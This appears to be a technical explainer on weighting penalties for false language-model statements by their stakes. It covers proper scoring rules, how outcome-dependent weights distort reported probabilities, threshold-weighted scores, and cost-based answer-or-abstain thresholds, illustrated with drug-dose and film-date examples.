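# Weighting penalties for false model statements by their stakes

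## What it means to weight a false statement by its stakes

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes make false statements. Developers who weight these statements by their stakes penalize a model more for high-stakes ones than for low-stakes ones when they train or test it. A statement's stakes are the harm to expect if it is false and someone relies on it.

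A user asks a chatbot when *The Godfather* came out, and it answers 1974. The film came out in 1972. Another user asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) an adult can take in a day, and the chatbot answers 8,000 mg. According to *Acetaminophen*, a consumer page from the US drug regulator, the FDA, the limit is 4,000 mg in 24 hours, and taking too much can cause liver failure and death. The wrong film date would probably do little harm. Yet the error rate, the share of answers that are wrong, rises by the same amount for both mistakes.

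Most tests of language models, including some designed to strongly discourage false statements, treat all wrong answers alike. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) put 6,000 questions to 36 models. Its score adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one and gives nothing for declining to answer. Only three models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. The test penalizes overconfidence harshly, but a wrong answer loses one point whether the question is about health, law or the humanities.

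Models with equal error rates can make errors of different severity. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded the answers of 21 openly available models to 10,000 questions on a severity scale from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6 percent of the questions, but the number of errors fell more slowly with increasing severity for DeepSeek. Using language models as graders, Wang found that 31 of the 210 possible pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different distributions of severity. The graders agreed with each other only moderately, so the exact count is not very reliable.

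### Losses, rewards and scores

Developers can apply a weight to a loss, a reward or an evaluation score. A loss measures how far a model's output is from what the developer wanted, and a reward measures how good the output is. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss or increase the reward. An evaluation score also measures the model, but taking that measurement doesn't change it.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. At each point in a huge body of writing, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is high when the actual next token had a low probability. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. The ordinary loss also doesn't depend on the consequences of an error, so a digit in a dosage table counts as much as a digit in a filmography.

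We should therefore expect some false statements. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show that models can learn regular patterns such as spelling but not arbitrary facts they have barely seen. (A hallucination, in this literature, is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.) If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The argument depends on how often a fact appears in the text, and the dose of a rarely prescribed drug may appear less often than the year of a famous film.

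Developers then refine the model, commonly with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) assigns each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. A developer could build a larger penalty for dose errors than for film errors directly into the reward.

Evaluation scores influence models less directly, through developers, who choose data, training methods and finished models partly by how well they score. Kalai and colleagues point out that this amounts to optimizing the score. They tested a simple safeguard on OpenAI's GPT-5. The model answered each question twice, and if the two answers disagreed, the safeguard was to abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". On a set of 4,326 factual questions, this cut wrong answers from 44 percent to 14 percent and right answers from 49 percent to 42 percent.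 A developer who looked only at accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, would have rejected the safeguard.

The same thing can happen when someone compares two models. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the older o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, 24 percent to 22. But o4-mini was wrong on 75 percent of the questions, against 26 percent for gpt-5-thinking-mini, because it almost never abstained. Accuracy treats a wrong answer the same as no answer, and even scores that separate the two usually penalize every wrong answer equally.

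### Scoring a stated probability

Besides answering or abstaining, a model can state how likely it is to be right. The usual standard for whether these probabilities are meaningful is calibration, which means that about 70 percent of the statements to which a model gives a 70 percent probability should be true. Weather forecasters use the same standard, so it should rain on about seven in ten of the days when they forecast a 70 percent chance of rain.

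Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell wet days from dry ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the word sharpness for the quality this forecaster lacks, which here means giving probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent.

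Gneiting and Raftery also give the standard account of how to score probabilities without giving forecasters a reason to lie. A scoring rule takes the stated probability and the actual outcome and returns a number. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true probability, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The literature mostly uses two strictly proper rules, the Brier score and the log score, both written here as losses. If q is the reported probability that a statement is true, and y is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, the Brier score is (q − y)². (Gneiting and Raftery sum over both outcomes, which only doubles it.) The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

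Suppose the chatbot's answer about paracetamol has a probability p = 0.7 of being right. If the chatbot reports q = 0.7, its Brier loss is 0.09 when the answer is right and 0.49 when it is wrong, so its average loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Its log loss is 0.36 when the answer is right and 1.20 when it is wrong, which averages 0.61. The table compares these losses with those for other values of q. The last column adds a rule that looks just as reasonable, the absolute difference between q and y.

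| Reported q | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier and log scores, the honest report has the lowest expected loss. Under the plain gap, the loss keeps falling as the report gets more extreme, so a model trained on it would learn to claim near certainty. The two proper rules also differ at the extremes. A wrong statement made with 99 percent confidence gets a penalty of 0.98 under Brier and 4.61 under the log score, and at 100 percent the log penalty is infinite.

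The pretraining loss is the log score applied to the next word, which helps explain why pretrained models tend to be calibrated. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of their later article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint OpenAI's plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

Neither rule's penalty depends on the stakes. Under the Brier rule, 90 percent confidence in a wrong answer gets a penalty of 0.81, whether the answer is a dose or a film's release year.

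### Three meanings of "weighting"

A developer who proposes to make medical errors "count nine times as much" could have any of three different schemes in mind.

One way to weight a false statement by its stakes is to multiply the question's whole score by an importance weight w. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, and the dose question has w = 9. A right answer to it then scores 9 and a wrong one −9. If the chatbot is 70 percent likely to be right, answering scores 9 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 3.6 on average and abstaining still scores 0, so it should answer, as it should without the weight. The weight therefore gives the model no reason to be more careful about any particular dose. It does make dose questions count for more than other questions, so a model that knows doses well ranks higher, and training may focus more on doses than on films.

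Another scheme keeps the reward for a right answer at 1 and raises only the error penalty λ, the number of points a wrong answer loses. If λ = 9 for the dose question, answering with a 70 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2, so the chatbot should abstain. If λ = 1 for the film question, the same 70 percent gives an expected score of +0.4, so it should answer. This comes closer to what most people probably mean by treating a dose with more care than a film date. Kalai and colleagues draw a similar contrast between invented acronym expansions and invented elevator capacity limits. They note that a one-point penalty, which favors guessing whenever the model is more likely right than wrong, does not suit every case. A high penalty reduces coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, so some people who need an answer about a dose will not get one.

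Both schemes assume one question and one answer. But a chatbot's reply to "how do I treat a fever at home?" may contain thirty claims, two of them false. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues count any response with at least one falsehood as an error, though they add that degrees of hallucination would be more natural for long answers. A finer method is to check each claim and give every false one its own weight. Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives an example from software that summarizes medical consultations. A summary that wrongly says the patient was vomiting may lead to the wrong care, while the same error about the patient's wife would probably have no effect.

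Reiter concludes that a system with more errors can be the better one if fewer of them do damage. Suppose one system makes five minor errors like the one about the wife, and another makes one minor error and one dangerous one. If a dangerous error has a weight of 10 and a minor one has a weight of 1, the first system loses 5 points and the second loses 11. A plain count of errors would rank the second system higher, and a rule that fails any summary containing a falsehood would fail both. Weighting claims individually also gives a model more ways to respond, since it can omit a risky claim, or state it less precisely, and still answer the question.

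### Far from the truth, or harmful

All three schemes need someone to decide which errors are worse. "Worse" can mean further from the truth or potentially more harmful, and a severity grade can record either.

Wang justifies the severity scale by the consequences of errors, contrasting a wrong publication date with an invented court ruling, but the grades don't measure those consequences. Low grades go to imprecise statements that keep the gist, higher grades to errors that would mislead a typical reader, and the top grades to confident fabrication. If a chatbot confidently invented a whole career for a forgotten film director, the fabrication would get a top grade even though it seems unlikely to hurt anyone.

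Distance is easier to define for numbers. Gneiting and Raftery describe scores that are "sensitive to distance", which give credit for probability placed near the true value. For a forecast that is a single number, the best known of these reduces to the absolute error, in the units of the quantity being forecast. On that measure the chatbot is off by 4,000 mg on paracetamol and by two years on *The Godfather*. The mathematics provides no way to convert milligrams to years, so somebody has to say how much each error matters before the two can be compared.

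Even within one kind of question, a false answer's distance from the truth can be a poor guide to its stakes. A dose that is wrong by one decimal place differs from the right one by a single character. ISMP, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in the United States, lists notations that readers often get wrong by missing the decimal point, so that "1.0 mg" becomes 10 mg or ".5 mg" becomes 5 mg. *Medication errors wake up call not to be ignored* describes an infant who died after receiving 5 mg of morphine instead of the intended ".5 mg".

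Measuring a numerical error by its ratio to the correct value, instead of by counting characters, still doesn't capture its stakes, because a decimal error can make a number ten times too large or ten times too small. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* covers 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit, six of which involved decimal errors. Five produced ten times the intended infusion rate and one produced a tenth of it. For paracetamol's 4,000 mg limit, a chatbot that adds a zero answers 40,000 mg, and one that drops a zero answers 400 mg. Both answers are wrong by a factor of ten, but a user who believes the lower one takes less than one standard 500 mg tablet and still has a headache.

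Harm also depends on what the reader does next. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) criticizes the usual categories of hallucination for ignoring the reader and only comparing a text with a reference. A falsehood that a user notices and discounts gets the same label as one that the user acts on. A larger error may even be safer, because it is easier to notice. Most people would stop and check a dose of 40,000 milligrams, which is eighty tablets, but someone in a lot of pain might well take 8,000 milligrams, which is sixteen. This is why we defined stakes as conditional on someone relying on the statement. How likely anyone is to rely on it is a separate quantity that is harder to know.

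### Four questions for the evidence

Whether stakes-weighting is a good idea depends first on whether honest reports stay optimal once the weights are added. Adjusting a proper score can easily make it improper. Gneiting and Raftery note that the "skill scores" common in meteorology, which rescale a forecaster's result against a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. If honest reports do stay optimal, experiments must still show whether training makes the model respond to the weights, for instance by becoming more careful about doses in particular. The model might instead ignore the penalty, decline every question, or find a way to score well without becoming more reliable.

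The other two questions are whether anyone can measure stakes well enough to use them as weights, and who sets the weights. Kalai and colleagues call assessing different harms "challenging", and users rarely say in a prompt how sure they need the answer to be. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues grant that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They prefer to state the penalty in the test question, where every model can take it into account, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. That makes the test fair, but the person asking about paracetamol hasn't stated a penalty, so somebody still has to choose one.

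## Theory: when weighted scores still reward honest probabilities

Suppose a developer multiplies each statement's Brier score by a weight the developer has chosen. If the weight depends only on information available to the model before it reports a probability, the model still gets its best expected score by reporting honestly. If the weight also depends on whether the statement turns out to be true, the model can score better by misreporting, and a short calculation gives the size of the distortion.

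### How far a weight moves the best report

Write Y for the truth of the statement (1 if true, 0 if false) and W for its weight. The capitals are a reminder that the model may not know either of them when it reports q. Every average below is an average given the context, meaning everything the model has to go on at that point. The expected weighted Brier loss is

E[W(Y − q)²] = E[WY²] − 2q E[WY] + q² E[W].

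As a function of q this is a parabola that opens upward, so its lowest point is where the slope, −2E[WY] + 2q E[W], equals zero. The best report is therefore

q = E[WY] / E[W].

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. Since the average of Y is p, we get E[WY] = p E[W] + Cov(W, Y), and so

q = p + Cov(W, Y) / E[W].

The covariance is positive if true statements tend to have larger weights than false ones, and negative if they tend to have smaller weights. If every statement about a dose has a weight of 9, true or false, the covariance is zero and the best report is p. The best report is also p if the weight is random but independent of whether the statement is true.

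Now let the weight be w₁ when the statement is true and w₀ when it is false. The formula becomes

q = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

Say a user asks whether two drugs interact dangerously, and the model puts the probability at p = 0.1. The developer worries about missed interactions and multiplies the loss by 10 whenever the interaction turns out to be real, so w₁ = 10 and w₀ = 1. The report that minimizes expected loss is then 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53. Its expected loss is 0.47, compared with 0.82 for an honest report of 0.1. The weights multiply the odds by w₁/w₀, here from 1:9 to 10:9.

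A developer who gives false statements the larger weight pushes the reports the other way:

| True probability p | Best report, true statements weighted 10 times | Best report, false statements weighted 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

The last column matters to anyone who wants to penalize false statements by severity. A chatbot whose paracetamol answer has a 70 percent chance of being right would get its best expected score by claiming 19 percent. A penalty the developer meant to make the model more careful would therefore make its stated probabilities wrong.

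We can estimate the stakes of the statement "the daily limit is 8,000 mg" before checking whether it is true, but a grader can only give it a severity grade after finding that it is false. We can therefore weight a probability score by stakes without distorting it, but generally not by severity grades.

But stakes estimates are only safe if the person or model making them has no access to the right answer. A grader might see the reference answer while rating the stakes and rate a question twice as high, on average, when the chatbot got it wrong. With p = 0.7, the best report would then drop to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or about 0.54.

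*Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) proves the same formula for every smooth, strictly proper score of a yes-or-no event, not just the Brier score. For forecasts of a single number, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that weighted scores favor forecasts that "adapt to the weighting in peculiar ways".

The absolute percentage error, one of the most popular error measures in business, has this problem. It divides the size of each miss by the actual value, which gives small outcomes a large weight. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. A forecaster who knew the process and announced the true mean every day had an average error of about 258,000, while a "pessimist" who announced 0.05 every day had about 14,000. The measure has no sensible best forecast here, since a number closer to zero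 always does better. In the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, between 9 and 52 percent of respondents used this measure.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The most extreme outcome-dependent weight is 1 when a disaster happens and 0 when it doesn't. With w₀ = 0, the formula gives q = 1 for any p above zero, so a forecaster scored only when disasters happen does best by predicting one every day.

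In *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) responded to a recent test by economists that multiplied the log score by a weight on the outcomes of interest. They showed that multiplying a proper score by any non-constant function of the outcome makes it improper. If the forecast is a whole distribution, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true probability density multiplied by the weight and rescaled to integrate to one.

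Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) argue in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the public routinely does this to forecasters. Economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 became famous for it, and few people asked how many other crises they had predicted. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public about the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. The scientists won their appeal after a long legal fight.

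Lerch and colleagues illustrated the effect by simulating three forecasters of a random quantity that averages zero over time. The first knows the true mean for each occasion. The second knows only the long-run average and always forecasts zero. The third, the "extremist", adds 2.5 to the first forecaster's number. The table gives the average size of their errors over all 10,000 cases, and over only the cases where the quantity exceeded 1.64, roughly the top 5 percent.

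| Forecaster | All cases | Top 5 percent only |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true mean | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always forecasts zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all cases, the extremist's error is about four times the best forecaster's, but the extremist scores much better on the extreme ones. This reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the best forecaster can anticipate nearly all of the variation, the ranking on extreme cases is correct.

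Selecting cases by the forecast doesn't cause this problem. A developer can fairly test a chatbot on all the answers it gave with more than 90 percent confidence, because a well-calibrated chatbot should be right on more than 90 percent of them. But a test set of answers chosen because they later hurt someone would favor a model that gives every answer low confidence.

### Quantities: weighting thresholds

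The repair for quantities is to turn the forecast into many yes-or-no questions and weight the questions. Take a forecast of tomorrow's rainfall, and let F(z) be the probability it gives to z millimeters or less. For each z we can ask whether the rainfall will be at most z, and score F(z) with the Brier score. Adding up these scores over all values of z gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, a standard proper score for quantities. The threshold-weighted CRPS puts a weight inside the sum:

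twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where y is the actual rainfall and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The weight depends on the threshold z, which the developer chooses in advance, and never on y. Each Brier score in the sum therefore has a constant weight, the covariance is zero, and the honest report stays optimal at every threshold. Matheson and Winkler had this idea in 1976, as Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, notes, and Gneiting and Ranjan revived it as their answer to the improper test.

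A small version with three thresholds shows why exaggeration no longer helps a forecaster. Suppose the true chances of more than 10, 50 and 100 mm of rain are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, and the thresholds have weights 1, 1 and 10. An honest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.09 + 10 × 0.0196, or about 0.54. An alarmist who says 0.5 for all three has a loss of 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.5 = 3.0, whatever happens. On a day with 120 mm of rain, the honest forecaster's loss is about 10.7, much worse than the alarmist's. But the tenfold weight on the 100 mm question also applies on the many days without a flood, when exaggerating increases the alarmist's loss.

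In the simulation with the extremist, Lerch and colleagues counted only thresholds above 1.64. The forecaster who knew the mean scored 0.018, the one who knew only the long-run distribution scored 0.019, and the extremist scored 0.575. They found a similar reversal in real forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. Across all quarters, a model whose parameters could drift over time beat a simpler model with fixed parameters, with a CRPS of 0.143 against 0.167 for forecasts one quarter ahead. When only the tenth or so of quarters with the highest inflation were counted, the simpler model appeared better, with 0.214 against 0.236. All four models also appeared worse at predicting the current quarter than at predicting a year ahead, which is hard to believe. Under the threshold-weighted score, the model with drifting parameters was again better, with 0.018 against 0.026.

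When only thresholds above some value r count, the score equals the ordinary CRPS with every value below r replaced by r, in both the forecast and the outcome. Two forecasts that differ only in how they spread probability below r get the same score, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. A weight that shrinks gradually below r but stays positive keeps the score strictly proper.

A related method, from *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025), works with other scores. It merges the outcomes nobody cares about into a single outcome called "other" and then applies the original score. A forecaster still has to get the total probability of "other" right, which removes the reward for exaggerating the rest. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) extends the method to forecasts of survival times. Lerch and colleagues saw no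 obvious way to fix the problem for single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) has since offered one.

### Yes-or-no statements: weighting decisions

A statement that is either true or false has no range of values to weight. But people use its probability to make decisions, and they differ in how sure they need to be.

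Suppose someone will avoid a drug combination if the reported probability of a dangerous interaction is above a threshold t. Let needless avoidance have a loss of t and a missed interaction a loss of 1 − t. Avoiding the combination then has the lower expected loss exactly when the true probability is above t. We can score a report q by the loss it leads to: t if q is above the threshold and there is no interaction, 1 − t if q is at or below it and there is one, and 0 otherwise. Call this loss C_t(q, y).

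Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, show that every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of such costs. They credit the most general version of the result to Schervish, who published it in 1989. In symbols,

S(q, y) = ∫ C_t(q, y) w(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

A proper score thus adds up the losses of decision-makers with different thresholds, weighting each threshold t by w(t). For the Brier score, w(t) = 2 at every threshold. If a statement is false, each decision-maker with a threshold t below q wrongly acts and loses t. The integral of 2t from 0 to q is q², which is the Brier loss. For the log score, w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at t = 0.5 and about 101 at t = 0.01 or t = 0.99, so the log score heavily penalizes near-certainty that turns out to be wrong.

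The developer can choose any non-negative w(t), and the score stays proper because the weight never depends on the outcome. If missing an interaction is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold that matters is t = 1/11, or about 0.09. So the developer might set w(t) to 20 for thresholds below 0.2 and keep the Brier score's weight of 2 above that. If a model reports 0.05 when the true probability is 0.10, its expected loss is then 0.025 higher than if it had reported 0.10, ten times the difference under the Brier score. If it reports 0.85 when the true probability is 0.90, its expected loss is 0.0025 higher, the same as under the Brier score.

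For the same tenfold difference in stakes, outcome weights instead move the report from 0.1 to 0.53. A person who acts on anything above 0.5 then makes the right choice, because the distorted report passes 0.5 exactly when the true probability passes 1/11. This is fine for a system that only outputs yes or no, but it's a bad idea for one that shows people its probabilities. A patient on several other medicines and a healthy adult may need different thresholds, and neither can tell that 0.53 means 0.1. Choosing whether to answer or abstain is also a threshold decision, and its threshold depends on the error penalty λ.

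Buja and colleagues expected this sort of tailoring to help most with simple models, such as linear ones, that can't fit the true probabilities everywhere, and less with flexible models. The gain might therefore be small for a large language model, which is very flexible. But its probabilities for facts that rarely appear in its training data may be as far off as a linear model's.

### Undoing the distortion after training

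Sometimes developers want outcome weights anyway. When a disease is rare, a classifier trained without them may learn little about the few positive cases, so developers commonly give those cases extra weight. If they know the weights, they can solve the formula for p and recover the probability afterwards:

p = w₀q / (w₀q + w₁(1 − q)).

With w₁ = 10 and w₀ = 1, a report of 0.53 converts back to 0.1.

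Caplin and colleagues tested this on pneumonia detection, using 112,120 chest X-rays, of which fewer than 2 percent had a pneumonia label. They trained neural networks with equal weights and with positive cases weighted 9 or 99 times as much as negative ones. The developers of a well-known pneumonia detector had used a weighting close to 99 to 1. Only the networks with equal weights produced calibrated scores. At 99 to 1, the formula predicts a score of 0.67 for an X-ray with a 2 percent chance of showing pneumonia, and the actual scores followed the predicted curves closely. After the correction, the scores from all three versions were close to calibrated.

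The correction assumes that training minimized the weighted loss. Caplin and colleagues propose checking this by asking whether replacing every instance of one score with another would have lowered the total loss. Their networks came very close to passing, but the researchers had averaged the scores of 80 networks for each X-ray, which they say probably helped because single deep networks are often overconfident. They also leave open whether the weights change what a network learns or only the scores it gives. If the weights do affect learning, no formula applied afterwards can recover what the network failed to learn.

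Converting reported probabilities back is also harder when false statements are weighted by severity, because w₀, the average weight a statement would get if it were false, varies from statement to statement. To convert a chatbot's 19 percent back to 70, someone would have to know w₀ for the paracetamol answer. A developer who knew that would already have an estimate of the stakes, and might as well have used it as the weight from the start.

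Choosing the training data by outcome has the same effect as weighting by outcome. If a developer adds examples of dangerous errors to the training set, the model's probabilities shift by the same formula, and the developer can apply the same correction if they know how many examples were added.

### Do weighted scores help to compare forecasters?

Statisticians disagree about whether using a properly weighted score helps a developer choose between two models. Lerch and colleagues doubt it. Their main argument uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the most powerful way to tell two hypotheses apart. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the best test of which one it is compares their unweighted log scores over all the data. A weighted score discards some of that information. In simulations, tests with weighted scores did not consistently beat tests with unweighted ones, even in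 a setup that Lerch and colleagues had designed to favor the weights.

The simulations also showed a problem with weights that covered only very extreme values. When the true distribution had a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values were fairly common, the tests increasingly favored the forecast that underestimated the probability of those values. A sample of 100 cases often contained no value extreme enough to be weighted, and the forecast that gave such values the lowest probability then got the best score. Most test sets probably contain few false statements that could seriously hurt someone, so a developer who weights only the worst cases could end up choosing the model that underestimates their probability.

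Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, reply that this misses the purpose of the weights. For someone who cares only about large losses, a forecast that is perfect for losses and terrible for gains is as good as one that is perfect throughout. They simulated two forecasts, one wrong only about low values and the other wrong only about high ones. Unweighted scores couldn't separate the two because they were equally wrong overall, but scores weighted toward high values more often favored the one that was right about high values. On daily returns of Deutsche Bank shares from 2009 to 2016, unweighted scores showed no clear difference between two models, while weighted scores showed that one predicted losses better and the other predicted gains better.

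De Punder and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a vase that holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver ball. He believes the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while Pam believes it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. Under the log score, Pam's beliefs are closer to the truth, mainly because she is right about the blue balls. But Jim is right about his chance of winning the car, and Pam thinks it is twice as high as it is. If we merge orange and blue into "not silver", Jim's beliefs are closer. De Punder and colleagues also extend the Neyman–Pearson lemma to cases where only one region matters, and prove that the log score with merged outcomes gives the most powerful test in those cases.

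I think Holzmann and Klar's case is closer to a developer's choice between chatbots, because no chatbot has the true probabilities for everything, and good scores on films can easily mask poor scores on doses in an unweighted average. Lerch and colleagues' warning about small samples still applies, so the weights should cover enough questions to include a fair number of errors.

### What propriety does not promise

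Propriety guarantees only that reporting the true probability gets the best expected score. It doesn't guarantee that a model's errors about p will be harmless, and Allen points out that changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two imperfect forecasts, even if both scores are proper.

Even a weight that depends only on the question can change what an imperfect model reports. Suppose a model is right on 60 percent of dose questions and 90 percent of film questions, gets equal numbers of each, and has learned only one level of confidence for both. With equal weights, its best report is 0.75. If dose questions have a weight of 9 and film questions a weight of 1, its best report is (9 × 0.6 + 0.9)/10 = 0.63. The covariance formula still holds, but the "context" in it includes only the information the model uses. This model doesn't distinguish doses from films, so within a single context,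 higher weights are correlated with wrong answers. The result may be what the developer wanted, since confidence on doses is now off by 0.03 instead of 0.15, but confidence on films is off by 0.27 instead of 0.15.

Propriety also assumes that the model doesn't choose the questions. An honest report has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a statement with a 70 percent chance of being true and about 0.01 for one with a 99 percent chance. A model that can choose what to say, as a chatbot does in a long answer, can lower its loss by making only obvious statements. It can even state a false film date, report a probability of 0, and incur no loss. Weights that depend only on the topic strengthen this incentive. With a weight of 9, an honest 70 percent on a dose has an expected loss of 1.89, which the model can avoid by leaving the dose out.

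## Theory: how error costs determine when to answer

Whether a model should answer a question depends on how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing, the model should answer when its probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Similar reasoning applies to numerical answers, such as a travel time or a dose, where an error in one direction may do more harm than an error in the other.

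### The cost matrix

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general method. Write a table with a row for each action and a column for each state of the world, multiply each entry by the probability of its column, and take the action with the best total. One of Elkan's examples is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment of x dollars. In terms of benefits to the bank:

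| | Payment is fraudulent | Payment is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +20 | −20 |
| Approve | −x | +0.02x |

Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one may prevent further fraud. If p is the probability that the payment is legitimate, approving it is worth 0.02xp − x(1 − p) on average and refusing it is worth 20(1 − p) − 20p. Approving is therefore better when

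p > (x + 20) / (1.02x + 40).

The size of the payment changes the threshold but not the estimate of p. The threshold is 0.60 for a $10 payment and 0.96 for a $1,000 payment. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment that has a 95 percent chance of being legitimate, although it would approve a $10 payment with the same chance.

### Answer or abstain

For a chatbot, the two actions are answering and abstaining. Answering has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p) and abstaining scores 0, so answering is better when

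p > λ/(1 + λ) = t.

| Error penalty λ | Threshold t | Expected score for answering at p = 0.70 | At p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 0.99 | −29 | −4 |

The penalty grows quickly near certainty. Moving the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 takes a penalty eleven times as large.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the classic version of this rule, for pattern-recognition systems that can reject difficult inputs. In the usual modern statement, an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c and a right answer has no loss. The system should answer when its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. This is the same rule with c = 1 − t, so an error penalty of 9 corresponds to a rejection loss of 0.1. If there are only two possible answers, the likelier one always has a probability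 of at least one half, so a penalty below 1 never makes abstaining worthwhile. A birthday has 365 possible answers, so a model's best guess can be much less likely to be right. If that guess has a 5 percent chance of being right, the model should abstain even when λ is only 0.1, because the threshold is then about 0.09.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies by input. The threshold then varies too, so one system can use λ = 1 for film dates and λ = 9 for doses and still make the best decision on every question.

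Developers may find it hard to put a number on λ, especially when they have to compare costs as different as liver damage and a wasted minute. They could instead cap the average cost of errors among the answers and have the model answer as often as the cap allows. Or they could fix the coverage and minimize the average cost of errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the model answers when the expected cost of an error is below some cutoff. A developer who sets a cap therefore also sets an error penalty implicitly.

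The effect of a cap on errors depends on how it weights them. If every error counts as 1, the cutoff applies to 1 − p, the chance that the answer is wrong, and is the same for dose and film questions. If a dose error counts as 9 and a film error as 1, the cutoff applies to 1 − p multiplied by that weight. A cutoff of 0.45 then lets the chatbot answer film questions when it is more than 55 percent sure and dose questions only when it is more than 95 percent sure.

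### Why only the ratio matters

Suppose a right answer earns B points, a wrong one loses C and abstaining still scores 0. The threshold becomes C/(B + C). An importance weight w multiplies both B and C, so the threshold stays the same, since wC/(wB + wC) = C/(B + C). Elkan compares such scaling to a change in the unit of account. A bank makes the same decisions in cents as in dollars. An error penalty λ does change the threshold, because λ is the ratio C/B.

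High stakes therefore don't always call for caution. If a right answer about an antidote does fifty times as much good as a right film date, and a wrong one does fifty times as much harm as a wrong film date, the two questions have the same threshold. Abstaining can also do harm, as when a parent whose child is choking loses time because the chatbot says it doesn't know. If a right answer gains B points, a wrong one loses C and abstaining loses A, the threshold falls from C/(B + C) to (C − A)/(B + C). With B = 1, C = 9 and A = 4, the chatbot should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure, instead of 90 percent. An estimate of stakes supplies only C, so someone still has to estimate A and B.

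Elkan warns developers to measure all these quantities from the same baseline, because missed opportunities are easy to miscount. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts 9 for a wrong one, and deducts 1 when the model declines a question it would have answered correctly. The missed answer counts twice, as a point not earned and as a point lost. This lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 9/11, or about 0.82, so the model answers at lower confidence than the developer intended.

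### Figures with a safety margin

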